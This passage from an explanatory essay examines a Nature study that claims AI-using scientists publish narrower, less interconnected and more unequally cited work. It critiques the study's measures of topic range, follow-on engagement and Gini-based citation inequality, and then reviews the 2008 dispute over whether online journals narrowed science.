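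The effect of knowing about a ruby also depended on competition. When a mountain became worthless once more than three players had chosen it, this knowledge no longer lowered earnings, though it still reduced exploration by about 20 points. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared. Competition in science seems to be nearer the milder end, since Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-on projects receive about 79% as many citations as the first projects.

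They found the same pattern in genetics. For Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes very low HDL cholesterol, a 1982 study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers followed it up. They didn't identify the gene responsible, ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, the early leads were weak, so scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991. Across 3,864 diseases, those with a promising but suboptimal gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to see a later breakthrough than those whose early leads were all poor.

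Much of that research predates the wide use of AI, so scientists evidently concentrate on data-rich topics even without it. AI may strengthen this habit, or AI papers may show it more clearly because scientists use AI where data already exist.

### When better AI might favour novel work

The streetlight model treats data as given. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, asked how scientists would choose their questions if AI could fill in the gaps between known results. He started from a model by Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider, *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), in which questions lie along a line and nearby questions tend to have similar answers, so each discovery also improves people's guesses about the questions near it. A scientist can work close to what is known, which is easier, or farther away, where the answer would improve guesses about more open questions.

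Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, added an AI tool that perfectly answers every question between two known results that are close enough together. For example, if scientists know the effects of a drug at 10 mg and 50 mg, the tool might supply the effect at 30 mg. It cannot supply the effect at 100 mg, because that is above the highest known dose.

Without AI, a discovery at distance d from the edge of knowledge has a benefit of d − d²/6q, where q reflects how much imprecision the people using the knowledge will tolerate. The subtracted part is the cost of having to guess about the gap. If AI can bridge the gap, that cost disappears and the benefit is simply d. Suppose q is 1 and research costs almost nothing:

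| Longest gap the AI can bridge | Distance the scientist chooses | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The scientist ignores the weakest tool, because a discovery within its reach would be worth only 1. With the middling tool, the scientist gives up some novelty to stay within its reach. Only the strongest tool makes research more adventurous than it was without AI. If research is expensive enough, the stage with the middling tool disappears and AI never reduces novelty. Where AI does reduce novelty, Gans regards this as a gain in efficiency, since the benefit in the example rises from 1.5 to 2.

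In this model, AI is used by people who apply knowledge, such as doctors choosing a dose, while the *Nature* study concerns AI used by scientists. In another version of the paper, which covers both uses, Gans finds that AI encourages scientists to consolidate established areas by making work there easier, which is closer to what Hao and colleagues describe. In *Growth in AI Knowledge*, Gans (2025) extends the approach to the whole economy and again finds that AI with limited coverage favours incremental research, while AI with broad coverage favours exploration.

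*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) uses different assumptions and finds the reverse order. It models firms that combine ideas from different fields, with AI doing part of the research. At first, more automation makes distant combinations easier, and firms become more ambitious. Past a certain point, AI helps rivals so much that any invention soon loses its market to the next one, and firms may return to safer projects. Competition discourages ambition in this model, whereas in the gem experiment it pushed people to explore.

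So theory gives good reasons to expect AI to change which questions scientists choose, but it doesn't reliably predict the direction of that change. The direction depends largely on who uses the AI, how scientists are rewarded and how capable the tools are. Gans also assumes that AI can only fill gaps in existing knowledge. The model doesn't cover a system that could extend knowledge beyond its current edge, and such a system would weaken the case for expecting narrower work.

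### Did AI make the papers narrower?

Knowledge extent and entropy give direct evidence only about whether AI papers are narrower than other papers. That claim is easily confused with two others, that AI made the papers narrower and that science as a whole has narrowed.

Two radiologists might both publish AI papers on lung scans. One has always studied lung scans and took up AI when it became useful. The other used to study rare bone diseases and switched because AI works better on lungs. AI changed only the second radiologist's topic, but the two papers look the same in the study's data. If most scientists who use AI resemble the first, AI papers will cluster in data-rich topics even though AI caused little of the clustering.

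Hao and colleagues partly addressed whether topic choice explains the narrowness of AI papers by comparing papers on topics with similar amounts of data. AI papers were narrower in each of the ten tiers of data abundance, so their concentration in data-rich topics does not fully explain why they look narrow.

More refined versions of the explanation are still possible. If the tiers are equal in size, each contains almost 190 topics, and AI papers can still gather in a few of those. The tiers also have the same weaknesses as the word count they are based on, and the researchers controlled for one factor at a time.

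The stratified analysis also creates a difficulty for Hao and colleagues' own explanation. If data abundance draws AI papers together, the gap between AI papers and others should shrink when the topics compared have similar amounts of data. They report that the gap persists, but not how far it falls below 4.63%. If it hardly changes, data abundance is not a major confounder, but it also cannot be the main reason for the gap.

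The study's career results suggest how much selection can matter. Overall, researchers who adopted AI published about three times as much as those who didn't. But when Hao and colleagues compared researchers who adopted AI in their third year with researchers of similar early productivity who never adopted it, the adopters were publishing only 9.61% more in their tenth year. The two figures cover different groups and career stages, so selection may explain only part of the difference. Nobody has made the equivalent comparison for topic range, where the overall gap was under 5%.

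Journals' choices may also explain part of the concentration. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), a separate study of AI and creativity in research, acknowledges that associations found in published papers partly reflect the preferences of reviewers and editors. If reviewers prefer AI papers that improve on a familiar benchmark, published AI papers will be more alike than the work scientists attempted.

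Hao and colleagues concede that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage between AI adoption and scientific impact". This caveat is about impact, but it applies at least as strongly to topic range. The abstract is worded less carefully, as is the University of Chicago's announcement, which describes scientists who use AI as people who "migrate" toward areas with abundant data. Migration is a change in what the same people study. The researchers could look for such a change because they tracked individual scientists across their careers. A useful first step would be to pool the papers of the 11,019 scientists who adopted AI in their third year and see whether their combined topic range shrank afterwards compared with that of their matched counterparts.

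Even that would not show whether the adopters had been about to change direction anyway. Settling the matter requires giving AI to some scientists and not others for reasons unrelated to their interests, for example through a lottery for computing time and technical help. Researchers would then compare all the later papers of winners and losers, including papers that didn't use AI, because comparing only the AI papers would bring back the selection problem.

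When researchers can't run a lottery, they can sometimes use an accident of nature or timing instead. Hoelzemann and colleagues relied on the overlap between human and mouse genes. Scientists can study a human gene more cheaply if mice have it too, so they tend to investigate shared genes early. Diseases differ more or less by luck in how promising those genes turn out to be, which let the researchers separate the effect of early findings from everything else that makes a disease easy or hard to understand. The sudden release of a tool that helps with only some problems, such as AlphaFold, offers a similar opportunity.

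### Has science as a whole narrowed?

The University of Chicago also states that AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics studied "overall" by 4.63%. This would not follow even if AI had caused the entire difference between the two groups, because the overall effect also depends on whether AI papers replace other work or add to it.

Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, two on each of 50 topics. Then ten AI papers appear, all on the same five topics.

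| | Before AI | AI papers are additional | AI papers replace others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in total | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| On the five topics that attract AI | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| On the other 45 topics | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Share on the other 45 topics | 90% | 82% | 80% |

AI papers would be far more clustered than the rest whether they replaced work on other topics or added to it, and the other topics' share of all papers would fall by a similar amount. But if the AI papers are additional, nobody has stopped working on the other topics. Comparing equal samples of AI and non-AI papers cannot distinguish the two cases, because it discards the number of papers on each topic.

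AI work may displace other research, because scientists' time, grant money and space in leading journals are all limited. A scientist who spends an afternoon training a model can't spend that time on fieldwork. But if AI makes scientists more productive, as Hao and colleagues argue, some AI papers must add to other research rather than replace it. The small number of AI papers also limits how much they can have displaced so far. A random sample of 1,000 papers from the whole collection would include seven or eight that use AI, and removing them would rarely change the sample's knowledge extent.

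A first step would be to measure the range of all papers together, year by year, much as Milojević tracked the breadth of entire fields over decades. A better test would count the papers published each year on data-poor topics and check whether the numbers fell, or grew more slowly, where neighbouring topics took up AI early. Any such effect would be most likely to appear in areas such as medical imaging, where AI papers are common enough that they could have displaced other work.

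## Fewer citations between papers that build on the same work

Knowledge extent and entropy describe where papers lie, but not whether the scientists who wrote them use one another's results. To study this, Hao and colleagues took groups of papers that cite the same earlier paper and counted how often the papers in each group cite one another.

### The measure and the result

Suppose n papers cite an original paper. If each of them also cited every member of the group that came out before it, the group would contain n(n − 1)/2 internal citations. Follow-on engagement (EG) is the actual number of internal citations, k, as a share of that maximum:

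EG = 2k / (n(n − 1))

For example, if five papers cite the same study of lung scans, the second could cite the first, the third could cite the first two, and so on, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 possible citations. If only three of those citations exist, engagement is 30%.

The researchers calculated engagement for 23.3 million original papers. It was 22% lower for AI papers than for other papers, and lower in all six disciplines. The 22% is a relative difference, such as a fall from 10% to 7.8%. Actual levels seem to be in that region, since in a large sample of pairs of papers citing the same work, one paper cited the other in 8.8% of cases.

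The abstract describes the result as a decrease in scientists' "engagement with one another", but the formula counts only citations between papers that build on the same work. Two teams can share code, argue at conferences and read each other's work closely without citing each other. The formula also counts self-citations, so a laboratory that publishes three papers in a row on the same problem can raise the figure by itself.

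Hao and colleagues picture AI-assisted research as a star, in which many papers cite a popular one in the middle but not each other. They call these groups of papers "lonely crowds". In a web, the outer papers would also cite each other. The researchers regard such dense links as typical of emerging fields, so they take the star as a sign that AI tools automate established fields instead of opening new ones.

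### Engagement and ambiguity

The measure builds on *Ambiguity and Engagement* (2018) by Peter McMahan and James Evans, a co-author of the *Nature* study. McMahan and Evans asked whether ambiguous writing draws scientists into discussion. Readers can accept a precise claim and move on, but an ambiguous one leaves them several interpretations to sort out among themselves.

Researchers used thesauri to list the possible meanings of words in about 1.1 million abstracts, then estimated each abstract's ambiguity from the range of meanings its words could have in context. They also examined the citation networks that grew from those papers. More ambiguous abstracts had slightly more integrated networks, according to Chan's (2021) research notes on the study, *increased word ambiguity in abstracts was associated with slightly lower modularity*.

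Modularity is the degree to which a network splits into separate clusters, and McMahan and Evans treated low modularity as high engagement. The *Nature* study uses the density of links instead, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose ten papers cite the same work and make 20 of the 45 possible citations to one another. Their follow-on engagement is 44% however those citations are arranged. If the papers form two groups of five, with every possible citation inside each group and none between them, the modularity is 0.5. If the citations are spread evenly over all ten papers, the modularity is lower, so McMahan and Evans would call the papers more engaged.

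The effect of ambiguity was also small. Chan puts it at about a tenth of the effect of the number of disciplines, or of how divided the subject was as a whole. The older study is therefore weak evidence that low density marks an established field, but it does suggest a harmless reason for some of the deficit. A paper that reports 94% accuracy on a standard dataset probably leaves less to interpret than one that proposes a new mechanism, so researchers who build on it have less to discuss with each other.

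### Lonely crowds or widely used tools

Hao and colleagues also studied paper families, each made up of an original paper and the later papers that cite it. They measured the distance in the embedding space from the original to its most remote citing paper. This distance was 3.46% greater on average for families of AI papers than for families of non-AI papers. The researchers conclude that narrow follow-up work on individual AI papers does not explain why AI research as a whole looks narrow.

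Conor Griffin, the Google DeepMind employee who raised the shared-vocabulary objection, sees the wider families as possible evidence that AI papers provide tools for many kinds of scientists. That would widen science. For example, a cancer researcher, a botanist and a neuroscientist might all use a program that outlines cells in microscope images, and cite the paper that introduced it. They would have no reason to cite each other, so engagement would be zero, even though none of them had ignored relevant work.

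Citation analysts already make a similar distinction. Bu, Waltman and Huang (2019), in *A multi-dimensional framework for characterizing the citation impact of scientific publications*, separate "deep" impact, typically within a fairly narrow research area, from "broad" impact over a wider one. They treat depth and breadth as separate from the number of citations, so a broad paper can be as influential as a deep one. One would expect few citations between the papers that build on a paper with broad impact.

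However, the 3.46% difference is weak evidence for the tools reading. It is small, and it met even a lenient standard of significance (p ≤ 0.1) in only 30 of 32 comparisons. The researchers also measured distance from the original paper, not from the centre of the papers that cite it. Suppose two citing papers sit at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). If the original is at (0, 0), the family extends 1 unit. If the original is at (0, 1), the family extends 1.41 units, although the citing papers are no more spread out.

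An AI paper may well lie apart from the papers that cite it. Most of those are non-AI papers, because non-AI papers are so numerous, and their abstracts lack its technical vocabulary. A non-AI paper is less likely to differ from its followers in vocabulary. The technical vocabulary of AI papers could therefore make their families look wider, even though it could also make AI papers look narrower as a group.

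Some evidence also counts against the idea that AI papers are cited as tools. People who use a program normally cite the paper that introduced it but not the earlier work it relied on, so papers that introduce tools should tend to have high disruption scores. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers have lower disruption scores than other papers, which suggests that many of the researchers who cite them work on the same line of research and know its history. This evidence isn't decisive, because AI papers often cite famous methods that thousands of other papers also cite, and that can lower the score of a paper that does introduce a tool.

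Both readings are probably right about some papers. Researchers could test which applies more often by comparing only citing papers on the same narrow topic. For example, if the tools reading is right, papers that use the cell program to study breast tumours should cite each other at ordinary rates, since their authors have reason to read each other's work. If they still cited each other less than usual, the lonely-crowd reading would be much more convincing. Hao and colleagues report no such comparison.

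### Whether more citations lower engagement

There may be no deficit to explain, because measured engagement can fall simply because a group is larger. The maximum number of internal citations grows roughly with the square of n, but reference lists don't get longer just because more papers cite the same work. Suppose each citing paper cites, on average, one other member of its group. Then k equals n, and the formula reduces to 2/(n − 1). Engagement is 20% with 11 citing papers and 10% with 21, although papers cite the group at the same average rate in both cases.

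AI papers receive about twice as many citations a year as other papers (98.7% more). If each citing paper cited a fixed number of the others, doubling the number of citing papers would cut engagement by about half, and an increase of only about 28% would produce the whole 22% deficit.

In practice, the number of other followers that each follower cites varies. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Direct Citations between Citing Publications*, counted the same internal citations for 2.9 million papers in computer science, a field that the *Nature* study leaves out. They divided the count by the number of citing papers, which gives k/n in the notation used here. The last column below applies their averages to an example group in each range.

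| Citations to the original paper | Average internal citations per citing paper | Example group size | Engagement at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–22 | 0.44 | 10 | 9.8% |
| 23–95 | 0.77 | 50 | 3.1% |
| 96 or more | 1.21 | 200 | 1.2% |

Papers that cite a popular paper also cite one another more. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to scientists searching for literature in the reference lists of papers they have already found. But these citations increase much more slowly than the group grows, so engagement still falls. Between the examples of 50 and 200 citing papers, it drops by about 38% with each doubling. At that rate, group size would account for a 22% deficit if AI papers had about 44% more citing papers than other papers.

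The estimate is less reliable for papers with few citations, because Huang and colleagues left out papers with no internal citations when calculating these averages. This hardly affects the upper two ranges, since almost every paper with 30 or more citations had at least one internal citation. Many papers in the lowest range had none, so 0.44 is too high for that range as a whole. Engagement may fall more slowly as groups grow in the lowest range, which includes most papers.

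It is also unclear how many more followers the typical AI paper has, because the doubling is an average, and a few very popular papers can raise an average considerably. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers had 152% more annual citations than other papers at the threshold for the top 1%, and 48% more at the threshold for the top 5%. The two groups differed much less lower down, and the share of papers with fewer than three citations in a year was only 2.49% lower for AI papers. AI papers are also newer on average, so their higher annual citation rate has had less time to produce a larger total.

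Group size could therefore explain all of the 22% deficit or only a small part of it. If the typical AI paper had twice as many followers, the expected deficit, based on the computer science figures, would be larger than 22%. The followers of AI papers would then be citing one another more than is normal for groups of their size.

Hao and colleagues do not report matching AI and non-AI papers by citation count before comparing engagement. They again found lower engagement among papers published from 2023 onward and among those listed in Web of Science, but a difference in group size could produce both results. Their controls for data abundance, funding and earlier impact apply only to topic range. The omission is surprising because they did account for size when comparing families, by measuring how far each family reached after a given number of citations. Plotting engagement against the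 number of citing papers would largely settle whether group size explains the difference.

Timing may matter as well. The formula assumes that every paper could have cited all the earlier ones, but scientists can't cite work that appears while they are finishing their own. Hao and colleagues found that citations to AI papers rise faster in the first years and fall faster after the peak. More of the papers citing the same AI paper may therefore have been written at the same time, which would make some of the missing citations impossible.

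### Pairs of papers that cite the same work

To study the effects of reduced engagement, Hao and colleagues sampled 590,325,130 pairs of papers that cite the same original work. In 51,723,984 of these pairs, one paper also cites the other. The researchers call these pairs engaged and the remaining 538.6 million disengaged, and they compared the distance between the two papers in each group.

At the median, disengaged papers were 18.11% farther apart than engaged ones, but the closest disengaged pair was 76.51% closer than the closest engaged pair. Hao and colleagues infer that papers without a citation between them usually cover less related subjects, but that some scientists unknowingly do almost the same work. They link this to AI, arguing that lower engagement leads to more overlapping research.

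The median result is expected, since scientists mostly cite work close to their own. Part of it is also built into the measurement, because SPECTER 2.0's training data included citations. If anything, the median favours the tools interpretation, because most of the absent citations are between less closely related papers.

The argument about overlap depends on the closest pairs, but there are more than ten times as many disengaged pairs as engaged ones, and a larger group has more chances to include an extreme case. If you draw ten numbers at random between 0 and 1, the smallest will average 0.091. If you draw 100, the smallest will average 0.0099, which is 89% lower, although all the numbers come from the same range. The effect on the pairs could be considerably weaker, because very short distances are rare in a space with many dimensions. Group size alone may not explain all of the 76.51%,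 but a fair comparison would draw equal numbers of engaged and disengaged pairs, as the researchers did with papers when they measured knowledge extent.

A minimum also depends on a single pair, which may be two versions of the same paper. If OpenAlex lists a preprint and its published version separately, they will have nearly the same abstract and references, and usually no citation between them. One such pair among 538.6 million would be enough to set the minimum. Multiple versions are a known problem in this kind of work. Huang and colleagues found papers that appeared to cite each other in a circle because someone had revised a preprint after its first release, and they discarded every network that contained such a loop.

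Hao and colleagues repeated the pair analysis with fewer dimensions and with cosine distance, and found the same pattern. Neither check equalizes the group sizes or removes duplicate records. They base their argument on the minimum distance, but their chart also marks the 1st percentile, which is a better guide to overlap because it doesn't shrink just because a group is larger and a few stray records can't determine it.

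The analysis also isn't specific to AI. Hao and colleagues split the pairs by discipline and by whether one paper cites the other, but not by whether the original work was an AI paper. Nearly all the pairs probably cite non-AI work, because AI papers make up only 0.75% of the collection. A paper with twice as many citations produces about four times as many pairs, so if AI papers were cited twice as often as others, they would account for about 3% of the pairs in a random sample. The distances therefore describe science in general, and the study contains no direct evidence that scientists who build on AI papers duplicate one another's work more often than other scientists do.

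Lower engagement alone would also add few disengaged pairs. If engagement falls from 10% to 7.8%, the share of disengaged pairs rises from 90% to 92.2%, a relative increase of only 2.4%. Duplication would rise much more than that only if the missing citations were mostly between papers on nearly the same problem. To check, researchers could take AI and non-AI papers with equal numbers of citations, find pairs of followers that lie very close together, and count how many have no citation between them. Reading a few hundred of those pairs would show whether they were repeated work, deliberate replications or two versions of the same paper.

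## How unequally citations are shared, and an earlier dispute over online journals

In every field of science, a minority of papers receives most of the citations. Hao and colleagues found that the imbalance is greater among AI papers. The top 22.20% of AI papers receive 80% of the citations, and the top 54.14% receive 95%. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, is 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for other papers. The researchers conclude that a small number of "superstar papers" dominate AI research. They call this a Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the tendency of well-known work to attract further recognition.

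### From two points to a Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient comes from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to study incomes. To draw one for citations, line up the papers from least to most cited. At each point along the line, plot the share of all citations that the papers up to that point have received. If every paper had the same number of citations, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the citations, the further the curve sags below the diagonal. With both axes running from 0 to 1,

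G = 1 − 2A

where G is the Gini coefficient and A is the area under the curve.

The two published shares give two points on the curve for AI papers. The top 54.14% of papers have 95% of the citations, so the bottom 45.86% have 5%. The top 22.20% have 80%, so the bottom 77.80% have 20%. Straight lines between these points and the two ends of the curve divide the area under it into three strips.

| Group of papers | Share of papers | Share of citations | Area of the strip |
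|---|---|---|---|
| Least cited | 45.86% | 5% | 0.4586 × (0 + 0.05)/2 = 0.011 |
| Middle | 31.94% | 15% | 0.3194 × (0.05 + 0.20)/2 = 0.040 |
| Most cited | 22.20% | 80% | 0.2220 × (0.20 + 1)/2 = 0.133 |

The strips add up to 0.185, so the coefficient is at least 1 − 2 × 0.185 = 0.63. A straight line is exact only if all the papers in a group have the same number of citations, and any inequality within the group lowers the real curve and raises the coefficient. The same points set a maximum of about 0.80, because a Lorenz curve can only get steeper from left to right. The published figure of 0.754 lies between these bounds.

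The coefficient can also be understood without a curve. The citation counts of two papers picked at random differ, on average, by 2G times the mean number of citations. If papers averaged 20 citations, two AI papers would differ by about 30 citations on average, and two other papers by about 28.

### Comparison with other papers

Hao and colleagues report that the top 22.20% of AI papers receive 80% of the citations. This means little without the matching figure for non-AI papers, which they plot as a curve but don't state. The Gini coefficient allows an estimate, because citation counts often roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which most papers have few citations and a small number have very many. In a lognormal distribution with the AI papers' coefficient of 0.754, the top 21% of papers receive 80% of the citations, close to the reported 22.20%. With the non-AI papers' coefficient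 of 0.690, the top 28% or so receive that share. The comparison is therefore probably between 22% of AI papers and about 28% of non-AI papers.

That difference is real, but citations to non-AI papers are also very unequal. And 22.20% of the study's AI papers would be about 69,000 papers, which is not a small number of superstars.

For comparison, *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) gives average Gini coefficients of 0.67 for papers from academic institutions and 0.58 for papers in journals. *Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* (2023) reports figures for several famous universities and journals, averaged over 1980 to 2010.

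| Papers | Most-cited share of papers | Citations they receive |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers in the natural sciences | 22% | 80% |
| Harvard | 22% | 78% |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 22% | 78% |
| *Nature* | 18% | 82% |
| *Science* | 19% | 81% |
| Average academic institution | 25% | 75% |
| Average journal | 29% | 71% |

The periods and methods differ, so small gaps in the table aren't meaningful. Still, citations to AI papers are about as unequal as citations to Harvard's papers, and slightly less unequal than citations to papers in *Nature*. Citations to a single scientist's articles can be even more unequal. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) reports an average coefficient of 0.81 for the articles of a group of world-leading scientists, with the top 10% of articles receiving 71% of the citations. A coefficient of 0.754 is therefore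 high, but not peculiar to AI.

### Age, uncited papers and field

Hao and colleagues compared 100 sampled groups of AI papers with 100 groups of non-AI papers. They do not report the groups' size or whether they matched them by publication year. Their t-test gives a very small p-value, but, like the median test on topic range, it mainly shows that the gap would reappear if they drew more groups from the same papers.

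Matching by year matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Suppose every old paper has 20 citations and every new one has 2, so papers of the same age are equally cited. A sample that mixes the two ages will still show inequality, and the amount will depend on the proportion of old papers to new ones.

| New papers as a share of the total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 |
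| 50% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.29 |

AI papers are newer on average, so their citations could look more unequal just because a few older papers have had more time to collect them than the many recent ones. However, the non-AI papers also span 45 years, which raises their coefficient. Without the age distribution of the sampled groups, it is hard to tell whether age raises the AI or the non-AI coefficient more.

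Age also affects how many papers have no citations at all. If a share u of papers is uncited and the coefficient among the rest is C, then the overall coefficient is

G = u + (1 − u)C

Suppose C is 0.65 for both AI and non-AI papers. If 30% of the AI papers and 11% of the others were uncited, the overall coefficients would be 0.755 and 0.689, almost exactly the published pair, even though inequality among the cited papers would be the same in both groups. Uncited shares can differ this much. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found that, excluding self-citations, 34% of the 1980 papers in Web of Science were still uncited after ten years, compared with 11% of those from 2010.

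Kozlowski and colleagues recommend counting citations over a fixed number of years after publication, including uncited papers, and adjusting for field and year. Hao and colleagues do not describe doing this for the Gini comparison. They did repeat the comparison using only papers from 2023 onward and again found more inequality among AI papers. That removes most of the age difference, although a paper from early 2023 has still had far longer to be cited than one from 2025.

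Another part of the study supports the claim about superstar papers better than the 22% figure does. Hao and colleagues compared papers at the same number of years after publication, so a difference in age cannot easily explain the result. AI papers received about twice as many citations as non-AI papers on average, but their advantage was less than 50% at the threshold for the top 5% and far larger at the threshold for the top 1%. A few papers at the very top must therefore have received much of the extra citations. If every AI paper had simply received twice as many citations as its non-AI counterpart, the Gini coefficient would have stayed the same, because it depends only on shares.

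The mix of fields is a smaller worry, because AI papers had a higher coefficient in all six disciplines. Disciplines are broad, though, and citation habits vary within them. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) compares five-year citation counts for preprints with those for matched journals. Citations were more unequal among preprints in every category, and the gap was largest in condensed matter physics and astrophysics and among the smallest in behavioural and evolutionary biology. So both the subject and the place of publication can affect inequality. AI papers' share of all papers is 18.6% higher in the most cited quarter of journals than in journals overall. If the AI papers in those journals draw far more citations than AI papers elsewhere, some of the inequality could come from the journals rather than from AI.

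### Inequality and the Matthew effect

A Gini coefficient measures how unequally citations are shared, and a Matthew effect is only one of the processes that can make them unequal. Scientists may cite a paper because it is already famous, or because it is more useful than the alternatives. The AI papers in the study include the 2021 article that introduced AlphaFold, which biologists have good reason to cite whenever they use the program. Citations to a few widely used tools would raise the coefficient even if scientists ignored what others cited.

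If fame drives the inequality, scientists are overlooking equally good papers and may be missing useful ideas. If usefulness drives it, the inequality mostly reflects how much scientists gain from a few good tools. The Gini comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to show citation counts to only some readers and check whether they concentrated on fewer papers than the others did.

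### Papers and people over the long run

Citation inequality among papers in science as a whole has fallen, although one might expect it to rise if AI makes citations more unequal. Kozlowski and colleagues followed journals that Web of Science covered throughout 1980 to 2020 and calculated the Gini coefficient of citations to each year's papers. With uncited papers included, the coefficient stayed between about 0.60 and 0.70 and fell by 5% to 8% over the period, depending on how many years of citations they counted. Most of the fall came between 1990 and 2005 or 2010.

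The main reason was that fewer papers went uncited. *The Memory of Science* (2016) attributes this to the growing number of references, as scientists published more papers with longer reference lists. Kozlowski and colleagues also point to the growing number of papers from Europe and Asia, which often cite papers that few others cite. The share of citations going to the most cited papers changed less. Counting citations within two years of publication, the share going to the top 10% of papers fell from 50% to 44% over the period, while the share going to the top 1% stayed at about 10%.

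Citations have become more unequally shared among scientists. Nielsen and Andersen (2021) studied 4 million authors and 26 million papers. They found that the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% of scientists rose from 14% to 21% between 2000 and 2015, according to *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023).

These trends are compatible because scientists write different numbers of papers. Suppose ten papers have ten citations each. If one scientist wrote five of them and five other scientists wrote one each, the first has half of all the citations. Co-authorship complicates this further because one paper can add to many people's citation totals.

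This matters for AI because scientists who use it publish about three times as many papers as those who do not. That difference could concentrate citations on fewer people even if citations were no more unequal among AI papers than among other papers. The Gini coefficients in the *Nature* study measure inequality among papers, so they would not show this effect.

### The 2008 study of online journals

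James Evans, who co-wrote the *Nature* study, had argued almost two decades earlier that online journals were narrowing science. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans cite that work when they introduce the conflict between individual and collective benefits.

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, publishers were putting journals online, including many old issues. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, published in *Science*, Evans (2008) reported that as more back issues came online, scientists cited newer articles and fewer different ones, and concentrated more of their citations on the most popular, even though they could now reach far more papers.

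Evans combined citation records from 1945 to 2005 with a directory showing which journals were online, how far back their online issues went, and whether access was free or commercial. The data covered 34 million articles. Evans compared each journal or subfield with itself over time to avoid mistaking differences between fields for effects of online access. The models also accounted for the year and for the length of articles and their reference lists.

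For each year, Evans counted how many different articles from the previous 20 years scientists cited, and used the Herfindahl index to measure how concentrated those citations were. The index is the sum of the squares of each article's share of citations. If four articles each have a quarter of the citations, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52.

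| Change in online access | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 15 more years of issues, free and commercial | Average age of cited work falls from 5.6 years to less than 4.5 |
| 5 more years of issues, free and commercial | Different articles cited from a journal each year fall from 600 to 200 |
| 5 more years of issues, free and commercial | Different articles cited in a subfield each year fall from 25,000 to 15,000 |
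| 10 more years of issues, commercial | Herfindahl index within a journal rises from 0.088 to 0.105 |

Free access slightly reduced the concentration of citations within journals, but it appeared to increase concentration on the central journals of a subfield.

Evans's explanation was that people search differently online. Scientists leafing through a printed volume pass articles on other subjects and may cite one, while those who search by keyword and follow links go straight to the relevant work and quickly learn which papers others consider important. This makes it easier to cite the same papers as others do, and small early differences between papers can grow, as in the Matthew effect. A similar concern now applies to references that people choose with the help of language models.

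The estimated effects become implausibly large over long periods. The model for articles within a journal multiplies the number cited by the same factor for each additional year online. If 5 more years cut the number from 600 to 200, then 15 more years would cut the original 600 to about 22. Some journals put several decades of issues online, and their older articles did not disappear from reference lists to nearly that extent. The direction of the estimates could still be right, but it would be a mistake to take their size literally.

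### Why the critics found the opposite

The Montreal researchers Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault, who study scientific publishing, responded within months in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (2008). They counted the citations that each of 27 million papers received within two or five years of publication. They used three measures: the share of papers cited at least once, the share of papers needed to account for 20%, 50% and 80% of citations, and the Herfindahl index.

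At the start of the twentieth century, only 10% to 20% of papers received a citation within two years. By 2005, 80% of medical papers and 60% of papers in natural science and engineering did. The share of papers that accounted for 80% of citations rose from 24% to 33% in medicine between 1990 and 2005, and from 23% to 28% in natural science and engineering. Citations therefore became less concentrated as journals went online. An increase in concentration between the 1960s and about 1990 had interrupted the long-run decline, and the humanities showed no clear trend.

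The Herfindahl index also fell, but this is the weakest part of their evidence. The index is 0.01 for 100 equally cited papers and 0.005 for 200, although citations are shared equally in both cases. A growing literature therefore lowers the index by itself, as Larivière and colleagues acknowledge.

The two studies disagreed partly because they used different baselines. Evans accepted that scientists cited more different articles each year, but argued that they would have cited even more without online access. Suppose the growth of science alone would have raised the number of different articles cited in a field from 100 to 150, but online searching held it to 130. Larivière and colleagues would correctly find a gain of 30 over the earlier number, and Evans would correctly find a loss of 20 from the number expected without online access.

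Larivière and colleagues conceded that their data did not include online availability, but argued that Evans's effect must be either marginal or an artefact, because most journals were online and citations were spreading out overall. This is a good argument against an effect as large as Evans estimated, which should have been visible in the overall figures, but it is much weaker against a small effect, because the growth of science could easily have hidden it.

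Another source of disagreement was how to treat uncited papers. Evans started from the references that scientists made, which leave out any paper that nobody cited. Larivière and colleagues started from all published papers, including uncited ones, and followed their citations.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with 4 citations | 5 | 5 |
| Papers with 1 citation | 0 | 3 |
| Uncited papers | 5 | 2 |
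| Gini coefficient, all papers | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Gini coefficient, cited papers only | 0 | 0.24 |

Suppose three uncited papers each gain one citation and no paper loses any. Inequality then falls across all papers but rises among cited papers, because the three newly cited papers join that group at the bottom.

Kozlowski and colleagues, including Larivière, later showed that the same reversal happens in real data. Between 1980 and 2020, the Gini coefficient rose by 4% to 7% when they worked from reference lists and ignored uncited papers, but fell when they included them. They prefer to include uncited papers, which is reasonable because the question is whether scientists neglect more of the literature, and uncited papers are the most neglected part of it. However, the estimated fall in the number of different articles cited would still be a narrowing under either method, so Evans's result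 does not depend only on this choice.

### Later replies

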